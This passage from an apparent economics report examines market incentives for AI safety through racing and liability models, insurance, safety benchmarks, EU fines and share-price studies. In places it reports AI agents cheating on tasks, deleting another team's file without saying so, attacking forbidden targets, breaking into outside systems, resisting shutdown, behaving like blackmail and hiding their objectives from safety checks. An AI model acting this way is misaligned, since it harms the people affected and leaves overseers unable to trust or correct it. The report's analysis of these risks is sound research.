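Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. The extra risk hurts the team only if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

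*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra rivals make the race more dangerous because each team becomes less likely to win, and so has less to lose from planning to be careless.

If everyone knows everyone's skill, the most skilled team always wins, but its lead over the runner-up, *Δ*, limits how careful it can be. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up could overtake by cutting its own to just under *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking would be worth about *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up and staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it stays behind only if *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*. The leader can therefore take full precautions when it is far ahead, but hardly any when its rival is almost level.

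Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own skill. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity and range of skill | Teams | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
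| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The race is always safest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals', but knowing everyone's skill can be safer than knowing only their own, as in the third row. Adding teams can also reduce the danger. When teams know only their own skill, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others if skill matters a lot.

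Capital markets could affect both enmity and information. Index funds that own shares in every developer should lower enmity, if the funds have any influence. But the benchmark results and financial details that help investors compare developers also show the developers how close their rivals are.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the winner takes the whole prize, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, the teams can't make agreements, and there are no customers or regulators. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a reader objected that systems need some safety to work in the real world. That is a good objection for everyday faults, but a system can work well for years and still cause a rare disaster. The model doesn't rely on limited liability, since its teams cut their precautions even though they would suffer the full harm of a disaster.

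### When the seller pays for accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models something closer to an ordinary market. One provider sells access to a language model to *m* competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider loses nothing directly. The moves come in this order:

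1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last move, because everyone anticipates what will follow. A firm's cost for each unit it sells, before the provider's fee, is

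*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *N*^*ρ*)^*β*

Here *N* is the amount of safety data the provider uses and *k* is the amount the firm adds. The provider's data is less relevant to any one firm, which *ρ*, a number between 0 and 1, captures. The cost with a perfectly trained model is *a*, while *b* measures how expensive accidents are and *β* how quickly extra data reduces them. If each data point costs the firm *λ*, it chooses

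*k* = *K* − *N*^*ρ*, where *K* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

or zero if the provider has already done more than *K*. *A* measures how much the firm's profit falls when its costs rise. *K* is therefore the total level of safety that the firm wants, and it tops up whatever the provider supplies.

Competing firms want more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the other agencies. It counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they are mostly a transfer from one agency to another. Adding more firms lowers *A*, though, because each firm then sells less and gains less from reducing its costs. Taking five firms and a *β* of 1, Tsoy's formulas give the following levels of safety, with the firms' own choice set at 100:

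| Similarity of the firms' products (0 to 1) | Firms' own choice | Best for the industry's total profit | Best for profit and consumers' gains together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 65 | 104 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 52 | 92 |

In both cases the firms' shareholders would jointly earn more if all the firms did less. When the products are very similar, the firms also choose slightly more safety than would maximize profit and consumers' gains combined. But the last column leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix, and it usually justifies more safety, except when training cannot prevent most of the harm, because safer products sell more and so cause more of the accidents that remain.

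The provider has the opposite problem, because its training helps every firm but it gets only a share of the benefit. It pays for the training before it negotiates the fees, and the firms have no reason to reimburse money it has already spent. If it charges a subscription, its bargaining power gives it half of the benefit, *ρ* is 0.5 and the firms are adding training of their own, it uses only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit.

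This shortfall does not necessarily make the products less safe, because the firms top up to *K* anyway. The main effect may be waste, because five agencies each pay for training that the provider could have done once. The products are less safe only if the provider's best investment would have raised safety above *K*.

Tsoy then works out what several kinds of regulation would do:

| Measure | Effect on the safety of finished products | Drawback |
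|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the firms' products | Rises if the standard is stricter than what the market already supplies | Firms may stop using AI |
| Minimum standard for the provider's model | Rises only if the standard exceeds what the firms would reach by topping up | The provider may leave the market |
| Higher fines for accidents | Rises, because *b* and therefore *K* increase | Lower profits and slower adoption |
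| Subsidies for safety training | Rises if the money goes to whoever decides the final level | Cost to the public |
| Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider | None | Provider charges higher fees |

A moderate standard for the provider can raise the industry's profit, because it requires the provider to do work that the firms would otherwise duplicate. Fines have diminishing returns. If *β* is 1 and firms still add their own safety training to the provider's, doubling the cost of accidents increases safety training by 41% and reduces accidents by 29%.

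Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The model also applies only if the seller loses money when something goes wrong. That is true when a customer gets bad advice, but what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face was not a case of bad service to a customer.

### When checking costs too much

Catalini and colleagues compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result, and concentrate on harm to outsiders. They use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Suppose that checking an agent's work costs $60 per task and would catch every error. The agent makes a serious error in 2% of tasks, and each error costs the user $1,000 and other people $10,000. The user skips the check because doing so saves $60, while unchecked errors cost the user an average of only $20 per task. The average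 cost to everyone, including the user, is $220 per task.

Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality because the work looks fine by the company's measures but hides a problem. They also expect checking to get harder. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so a company that automates junior jobs trains fewer future experts, while its senior staff turn their knowledge into training data for their replacements. The paper's proposed remedies are liability for rare, severe losses and public investment in verification.

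The three models disagree about what competition does, mainly because they make different assumptions about who suffers from an accident and what safety costs:

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Tsoy | Catalini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Every team, including the winner | The firm selling the product | Largely outsiders |
| What safety costs | Speed | Money | Scarce human time |
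| Effect of more competition | Usually less safety | More safety than suits the industry, though sometimes less in total | More pressure to skip checks |

The sharpest disagreement is over how the number of leading developers affects safety. Tsoy argues that extra providers would lower fees without changing investment in safety, because they affect only how the provider and the firms divide the money. In the racing model, adding teams can move the outcome from full precautions to a 60% chance of disaster. Much depends on whether being first is worth far more than having a good product.

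*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) offers a way to decide which model applies. Trout separates accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt outsiders, and small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cost more than $100 million. Customers notice frequent faults, so a developer that stopped its models inventing facts would win business from its rivals. But no developer gains customers by preventing a disaster that probably wouldn't have happened that year anyway. Safety research also tends to help competitors, who can copy the results without sharing the cost.

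Trout's evidence that developers neglect rare disasters is suggestive at best. It includes reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted more priority for safety research. Fewer chose "much more" when the question also mentioned everyday problems such as biased decisions. The survey measured opinion rather than spending. Still, the distinction between rare disasters and everyday problems seems right, and it makes the models more compatible than they look. Tsoy's model describes the travel agency's chatbot well, and the other two are better guides to agents that break into other people's systems.

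### Liability

Liability should lower the valuation of a dangerous company, but limited liability weakens this effect because a bankrupt company cannot pay.

In 2025 Trout judged that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a $20 billion claim, but that start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Trout thought OpenAI and Anthropic might need new money from nervous investors. Anthropic's finances have since improved so much that it could now easily pay such a claim.

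Trout previously thought that inability to pay was the main problem, but now considers the race for market share at least as serious. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, because they believe that far more depends on winning. This is an intuition, not evidence, but it fits the racing model, in which teams that bear all the harm from a disaster still cut their precautions. If the intuition is right, liability should influence ordinary investors more than it influences founders who control their companies.

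Competition can also weaken the legal standard. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts often judge that by what the rest of the industry does. If every developer skips a precaution, a victim will find it hard to show that one of them was negligent. Strict liability avoids this difficulty because a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

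Tsoy's finding that it doesn't matter whether the provider or the firms are liable holds only if both can pay. If a small travel agency would go bankrupt, moving the liability to a rich provider changes who bears the loss and gives the provider a reason to prevent it. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that companies took less care when they could not pay for the harm. One of them, on oil and gas drilling, also found that compulsory insurance improved outcomes.

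### Insurance

Insurance turns the risk of a rare loss into a yearly premium, which investors can see in the company's costs. Suppose a developer needs $2 billion of cover, and an insurer charges 10% of that a year if the developer is careless and 6% if it is careful. A careful developer then saves $80 million a year. If investors value the company at 20 times its yearly profit, that saving adds $1.6 billion to its valuation, even if no accident ever happens.

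Insured companies have less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by making customers bear part of each loss, inspecting their work, refusing cover or paying for safety research. Car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Competition between insurers can undermine such efforts, because after one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price. American Nuclear Insurers doesn't have this problem because it has a monopoly on some compulsory cover for nuclear plants, and it works extensively on preventing losses.

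AI developers already have insurance for many everyday claims. But Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which include many of the worst things an AI system might do. Trout therefore wants governments to make insurance compulsory, and thinks its success would depend on the details.

A weak insurance rule would apply to many companies and many small harms, require only about $100 million of cover, and allow exclusions. It would also let large developers insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would have little reason to challenge their parent companies. Trout prefers a rule that applies only to the few most advanced developers, requires at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and bans such exclusions and self-insurance through subsidiaries.

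Private insurers would probably not sell that much cover voluntarily. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might offer several hundred million dollars at 6% to 10% of the insured sum, and that the market would fail much beyond $500 million. Governments could then push developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or force insurers to share the risk in a pool. A mutual would be useful in a race because rivals such as Anthropic and OpenAI would help pay for each other's accidents, so each would have a financial reason to insist that the other take precautions.

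Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research. The proposal also relies on insurers to judge risks that, as Trout admits, have almost no case law or record of losses. An insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one will charge both the same, and the $80 million reward for care will disappear.

### Public safety scores

Buyers and investors can reward safety only if they can see it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out that most published safety figures come from developers. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan began publishing its own in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

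*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

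Differences this large could affect sales. If a bank refused to buy any model that cheated in more than 5% of runs, Google would lose the bank's business to OpenAI or Anthropic, and Google's investors would have a reason to ask about the score. A single percentage is also easy to repeat and to add to a company rating such as PitchBook's, which gives no credit for safety. Publicity raises Tsoy's *b*, because a firm whose product misbehaves loses more customers when customers can compare it with others.

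Good scores on one test may not carry over to another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model that cheated least, attacked forbidden targets in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). In its work on cheating, AISI treats the measured rates as minimums because an automated monitor can miss cases.

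Scores are least informative about rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs has only about a 5% chance of appearing in 500 tests. Frequent cheating may still be a useful warning sign, a view quoted in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Frequent cheating is therefore a good reason to worry, but a low cheating score can't show that a disaster is unlikely enough.

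### Fines under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lets regulators intervene without waiting for victims to sue. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%" (August 2026). The maximum would be $1.95 billion for a company with annual revenue of $65 billion, Anthropic's run rate in July.

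A $1.95 billion fine looks tiny beside the $100 billion accident in the invented example. But the accident had only a 2% chance of happening, whereas a regulator can fine a company for missing precautions even when nothing has gone wrong. Investors in that example would choose the supervised agent if the autonomous one's expected cost rose by more than $1 billion. A $1.95 billion fine would be enough if the chance of receiving it were above about 51%. The probability of detection therefore matters as much as the size of the fine, but Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which leaves out detection, the hardest part.

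A fine based on turnover has little effect on a company with no turnover. Recursive, which had no product when investors valued it at $4.65 billion, would face a fine of at most €15 million, less than half a percent of that valuation. The Commission's power to restrict access to the European market could worry such a company's investors more, because they are paying for future sales.

The Act may also not cover accidents before a product goes on sale. The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026) says some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers the tests in which agents broke into other companies' systems.

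### Losses too large to insure

All these measures get weaker as the possible loss grows. Trout estimates that even companies with several large policies can buy no more than about $20 billion of cover in total. American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital, which must also support every other risk they insure, including hurricanes and car crashes.

In the invented example, a start-up with no other assets could do $100 billion of harm. Suppose the law made it buy $20 billion of insurance at a price equal to the expected claims, which is 2% of $20 billion, or $0.4 billion. Even after the premium and the small amount victims could collect from the company itself, its investors would expect to gain $1.54 billion from the autonomous agent, compared with $1 billion from the supervised one. The two expected gains would be equal only if the start-up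 had to buy about $47 billion of cover, more than twice what Trout thinks anyone can buy.

No insurer could pay out after human extinction, which some researchers consider possible. Trout partly answers this by arguing that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the chance of the largest ones. That is plausible for a monitor that detects an agent leaving its test environment, but it is less plausible that such precautions would help against dangers that appear only in much more capable systems.

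Trout also suggests that the government could act as the insurer of last resort and charge developers according to their risk. If no payout were possible, the premium would in effect be a tax on risk, which the government could spend on safety. Investors would feel the charge before any accident, even if the company could never have paid for one. But officials would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, while developers argued for a low number. In the example, the charge would have to exceed $1 billion to change the investors' choice. If officials put the chance of the $100 billion accident below 1% when it was actually 2%, the charge would be too small. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a power to block risky training. Officials using it would still have to judge which training was too dangerous, though they would not have to put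 a price on disaster.

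## Do share prices rise when companies announce AI?

Economists have checked several times, and on average a listed company's shares barely move when it announces AI. If investors paid extra for AI, the shares should rise. Share prices are in some ways better evidence than funding rounds, because they change within minutes of an announcement and reflect bad news as well as good. A funding round shows what a few investors agreed to pay after private negotiations.

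### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much of a price change came from a piece of news. Researchers first look at how the share usually moves with the market, often over 100 or more trading days before the announcement. The standard formula, the market model, is

expected return = *α* + *β* × market return

where *β* is how strongly the share responds to the market and *α* is its average daily drift. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a window of a few days, which usually starts a day or two early in case the news leaked.

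Suppose that an invented company with an *α* of 0.02% and a *β* of 1.2 announces an AI agent on a Tuesday:

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.5% | +0.62% | +0.9% | +0.28% |
| Tuesday | −1.0% | −1.18% | +1.5% | +2.68% |
| Wednesday | +0.3% | +0.38% | 0.0% | −0.38% |
| **Total** | | | | **+2.58%** |

The share rose by only 1.5% on Tuesday, but it would normally have fallen with the market, so the abnormal return is larger.

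A three-day rise of 2.58% after a single announcement could easily be chance. If the company's abnormal returns typically vary by 1.5% a day, their three-day total typically varies by 1.5% × √3, or about 2.6%. The average of 100 independent announcements would typically be off by only about 0.26%, so an average rise of 2.58% would be very unlikely to be chance.

The method captures only the reaction to surprises. If investors already expected the agent, they bought the shares before the measurement window. The method also can't separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive together, such as a product launch and a profit warning.

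### Announcements by ordinary companies

Between 2009 and 2018, 77 large American companies outside the software industry announced 341 products with AI built in. The companies' average abnormal return over the five days around each announcement was −0.01%. Abnormal returns were positive for 173 announcements and negative for 168, and their standard deviation was 3.1 percentage points. If the announcements were independent, the true average was probably within about a third of a percentage point of zero.

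Investors did react to individual announcements, but they seem to have cared more about whether the company could sell the AI than about the AI itself. The power of a company's marketing department, measured by the number, rank and pay of its marketing executives, helped predict the reaction. Returns were about 0.72 percentage points higher at companies with strong marketing departments than at those with weak ones.

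The same announcements offer a rough test of whether investors reward autonomy. On average, share prices responded no better to products whose AI completed a task without human intervention than to the others, although a strong marketing department helped the autonomous products more. The autonomous group mixed driverless vehicles with chatbots, and all of these products predate today's agents. The result is weak evidence about 2026, but it counts against the idea that investors will pay more for anything that works by itself.

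The British results are similar. *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns* (Kurter and Bhatti, 2025) covers 138 announcements made from 2019 to 2023 by 53 companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. The average abnormal return on the day of the announcement was 0.114%, too small to distinguish from zero. Early adopters and companies with high credit ratings had significantly negative returns. Kurter and Bhatti interpret this as investor caution, with tentative signs that companies benefit from letting a competitor go first.

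The average may be near zero because investors respond differently to different announcements, rather than because they ignore AI. *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings* (2025) supports this explanation. It sorts mentions of AI in American companies' annual reports from 2005 to 2018 into actionable, speculative and irrelevant. Actionable mentions, which set out a clear plan for using AI, were associated with a higher company value, especially the first time they appeared. Speculative and irrelevant mentions had no effect. The companies with clear plans later spent more on research and filed more patents, so investors seem to have told them apart from companies that were only talking.

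Laviola, Renzi and colleagues sorted announcements of AI investments by motive and by whether the investment involved people inside or outside the company (*Artificial intelligence investment announcements and stock prices*, 2025). Abnormal returns were positive for economically motivated investments involving people inside the company. Results were mixed for socially motivated investments involving people outside it, and investments driven by the technology itself had no significant effect.

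These findings are evidence against the idea that any mention of AI raises a company's share price. But most of the announcements were made before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and far fewer people were buying shares because of AI then. Most of the companies also used AI rather than developed it. A chatbot is a small part of a bank's business, whereas investors in an AI developer are betting on the technology itself.

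### The 2026 fall in software shares

Agents have had a much clearer effect on the shares of companies they might replace. On Friday, 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, that automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. The following Tuesday, shares in data, software and professional services companies fell sharply in Europe and the United States. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reported that some investors saw the plug-ins as the main cause. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns both Reuters and the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18%.

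Investors seem to have considered which parts of these businesses an agent could take over. According to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, the plug-ins threatened Thomson Reuters' software for automating legal work, which the company was counting on for growth, more than its legal database.

The plug-ins can't explain the whole fall. The Edge Singapore reported that a fund of American software shares fell 4.6% that Tuesday, its sixth straight daily loss, so the losses had begun three trading days before the launch. The fund had dropped 15% in January, its worst month since 2008. Thomson Reuters had lost nearly half its value in a year, and earlier that week an analyst had cut his target price for its shares from C$300 to C$190. The delay is also odd, because investors who thought the plug-ins were important could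 have sold on Friday or Monday.

A rough comparison suggests that the plug-ins still account for some of the losses. Thomson Reuters fell about 13 percentage points more than the software fund on the same day, and RELX and LegalZoom, which also sell legal products, were among the other heavy losers. A general loss of confidence in software would not obviously have hit legal companies hardest.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applies the event-study method to a similar episode later that month. Anthropic had promoted agents that modernise old software, including programs in COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks still use. The analysis covers eight companies that earn money from maintaining or replacing such systems, such as IBM and Accenture, and 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on them. It measures their returns against seven other large software and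 internet companies, with 24 February as the event date:

| Average abnormal return | Day before to day after | Event day and day after |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that service old systems | −6.39% | −0.92% |
| Financial companies that use them | −2.61% | +0.26% |

The service companies lost the most, which is consistent with investors expecting agents to take over their work. Almost all the loss came on 23 February, when CNBC covered the story, so the result depends heavily on including that day. The fall among financial companies is harder to explain, because cheaper modernisation should help them. Their shares may have fallen for an unrelated reason, or investors may have worried about the disruption.

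*AI Agents in Financial Markets* presents this as an illustration, which is right for such a small sample. The eight service companies' share prices reacted to the same news on the same day, so they are closer to one observation than to eight. The comparison group is also a problem because it includes software companies, such as Salesforce and Adobe, that agents might replace too.

Software shares then rallied in late summer and slumped again in the autumn, according to The Information's *ServiceNow Builds an AI Weapon to Target Salesforce Customers*. Cowork may again be one reason for the slump. In November Microsoft's shares fell about 2% after Anthropic launched tools for spreadsheets, whiteboards and data dashboards, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Stock Fell After Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets to Rival Excel* (2026). Falls of that size are common, so this one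 is weak evidence by itself that the launch affected the price.

The sell-off is good evidence that investors take seriously the threat agents pose to established companies, but much weaker evidence that they reward developers for making agents more autonomous. Anthropic was still private in February, so it had no share price to rise, and the money incumbents lose may go to customers through lower prices. A cheaper legal product that asked for approval at every step might also have frightened Thomson Reuters' shareholders.

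### Winners and losers around model releases

If some companies lose when AI improves, others may gain. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) looked for both groups using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. They combined weekly growth in its traffic, spending and users into a measure of AI use. A company's "AI exposure" is how strongly its share price moves with that measure, after accounting for overall market movements.

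They then examined 29 releases by five leading developers between January 2024 and April 2026. From the release day to five trading days later, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on returns shrank the gap to 0.9%, which was only marginally significant. Exposed companies also did better in ordinary weeks. Over the whole sample, they beat the least exposed by about 0.6% a week, or more than 30% a year, which is too much to last. Borri and colleagues warn that their two years of data cover an early and unusually fast phase of AI adoption.

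It is also unclear exactly what the measure captures. The most exposed company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was AppLovin, which makes advertising software for mobile apps. AMD was among the most negatively exposed, although it sells chips for AI. The average for technology companies was close to zero.

The data allow one test of agents specifically. Borri and colleagues counted a request as agentic if the model called an outside tool, such as a weather service. These requests grew from almost none of the text that models processed on OpenRouter in 2024 to 52% of it. Companies whose shares moved with agentic use had somewhat higher returns, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Even a precise estimate would not isolate the effect of autonomy, because an agent that looks up the temperature and waits for a reply counts the same as one that works all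 night.

### Why bond yields fall when AI improves

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for the effect of AI in US government bonds, which have no direct connection with any AI company. A bond's yield is the annual return from holding it until the government repays it, and falls when the bond's price rises. The 2026 version of their paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on some bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, and were still lower six weeks after the release.

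To see whether this was chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how yields moved around those. In the 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time, even after correcting for testing many bonds. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%. Forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved their predicted date for general AI earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the releases where the date moved earlier, so the bond market seems to have reacted to faster progress.

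The direction of the change is a puzzle, because economic theory suggests that faster progress should raise yields. In a simple version of the theory, leaving out uncertainty, the yield after inflation is roughly

*y* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The remaining term, *δ*, is the annual chance of an event that makes savings pointless, such as human extinction or an end to scarcity. People who expect to be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save, so they buy fewer bonds and yields rise.

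Falling yields could therefore mean investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome is less likely. With *γ* at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Across 30 releases, these declines would total 1.47 or 2.93 points, respectively. It is hard to believe that AI breakthroughs lowered investors' growth expectations that much, or that investors had thought extinction or limitless wealth so likely to begin with.

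Andrews and Farboodi agree that these numbers are surprisingly large, and they discuss several ways yields could fall even though investors expect AI to increase growth. AI might enrich shareholders while threatening the incomes of people who keep their savings in safe bonds, which would make those people save more. The gains might also go mainly to wealthy people, who save much of any extra income. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) also challenge the pessimistic reading in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, arguing that faster growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. If this were the main reason yields fell, the cost of insuring against an American default should also have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern.

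The result also depends on which models are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended the 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's analysis to 47 models, 23 of which anyone could download and modify. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around releases of closed models and rose by about as much around releases of open ones, so the two effects roughly cancelled out when he combined all the models. He found no meaningful difference in yield changes between releases that led forecasters to revise their dates for general AI in different ways, which weakens the case that yields respond to the speed of progress. Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may care more about who will profit from it, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

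The bond results suggest that investors take large economic effects from AI seriously, but they don't show whether investors welcome those effects. They also don't show general enthusiasm for AI shares. The S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, whose chips many AI developers use, mostly moved no more than usual around the same releases.

### A study that would measure autonomy

Most of this research treats AI as a single category, so it cannot show whether markets reward dangerous behaviour. It would usually put an agent that asks for approval before each payment in the same group as one that never asks. The research on older products did separate out autonomous AI, but none of these studies tests how markets react to self-modification or unprompted persistence.

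A better study would collect every launch and major update of an agent by a listed company since 2024, including updates that restrict what the agent can do. Two people who had not seen the share prices would record whether a person must approve the agent's actions, whether it can change its own code or instructions, and whether it starts work unprompted. They would also record how capable it is, since more autonomous agents are often better in other ways. Researchers could then estimate

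*CAR* = *a* + *b*₁*A* + *b*₂*M* + *b*₃*P* + *b*₄*C* + other factors + error

where *CAR* is the total abnormal return over the window, *A* stands for autonomy, *M* for self-modification, *P* for unprompted persistence and *C* for capability. A positive *b*₁ would mean that shares rise more for a more autonomous agent than for an equally capable one that needs more approval.

The most useful announcements would be updates that change only one of these features. Suppose a company launches an agent that needs approval for every purchase, then drops the requirement three months later. The agent is no more capable than before, so the abnormal return after the second announcement mostly reflects the added autonomy. If another company adds an approval step after an accident, the return is harder to interpret, because the accident would also affect the share price.

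Such a study would need about 300 announcements to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in returns of one percentage point, and about 1,200 to detect half a point. These estimates assume that returns vary as much as they did for the 341 older products and that half of the announcements involve high autonomy. Google and Microsoft are also so large that a single agent seldom matters much to their share price, while most companies that sell only agents are still private. Anthropic's listing adds one important share price, but one company can't supply hundreds of announcements.

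The researchers should also follow the shares for at least a year after the announcement. If shares that rose on news of greater autonomy later did worse than similar shares, investors had probably overpaid, as the catering theory requires. If the gains lasted, the rise more likely reflected a reasonable estimate of what the agents would earn.

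## What happened when Anthropic told shareholders about danger and then slowed down?

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 gave American investors their first chance to buy shares in a company devoted to frontier AI. Less than four weeks before the listing, the company had warned them at length about the dangers of its own technology. Eleven days after it, the company postponed its next model to work on safety. If investors cared only about how fast a developer moves, both steps should have lowered the share price.

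### The prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a document of roughly 300. Many are ordinary, such as competition and regulation, but Anthropic also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Several of its warnings concern the behaviours that investors praise.

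Anthropic tells investors that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It adds that agents may work too fast for human reviewers to follow, and that AI models, including its own, have tried to resist shutdown and behaved in ways that resemble blackmail (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It also discloses that four of its models broke into outside systems during security tests, one more than it had reported in an earlier published review.

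The warnings about self-improvement are more specific. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to catch it, or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warns that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safeguards, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

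It is hard to know how much weight to give these warnings. Shareholders can sue if a prospectus leaves out an important risk, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. The State of AI points out that talking about extinction had done Anthropic little harm for five years, and had even helped it stand out from competitors, whereas its officers and directors have to sign the prospectus. Signing discourages them from understating a danger, but not from overstating one.

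Mills calls the prospectus unusually candid. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger "quite a lot", because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as routine. They may both be right, since it is candid for a prospectus but milder than what Anthropic's own staff say. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Chief executive Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 25%.

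Even investors who believe these numbers have little reason to pay less for the shares. If everyone dies, Anthropic's shares will be worthless, but so will government bonds, houses and cash. Investors can't avoid that loss by buying something else, so the risk doesn't make Anthropic a worse investment than other companies. A smaller disaster that ruins Anthropic but not the rest of the economy should matter much more to its shareholders.

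The prospectus warns about recursive self-improvement but also gives investors a reason to want it. Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", as the core business plan in the prospectus, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The one price movement he reports from that week followed news about revenue, not danger. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, marked Anthropic down by about 4% after news that revenue had grown by "only" 45% in three months.

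### What shareholders can and cannot force

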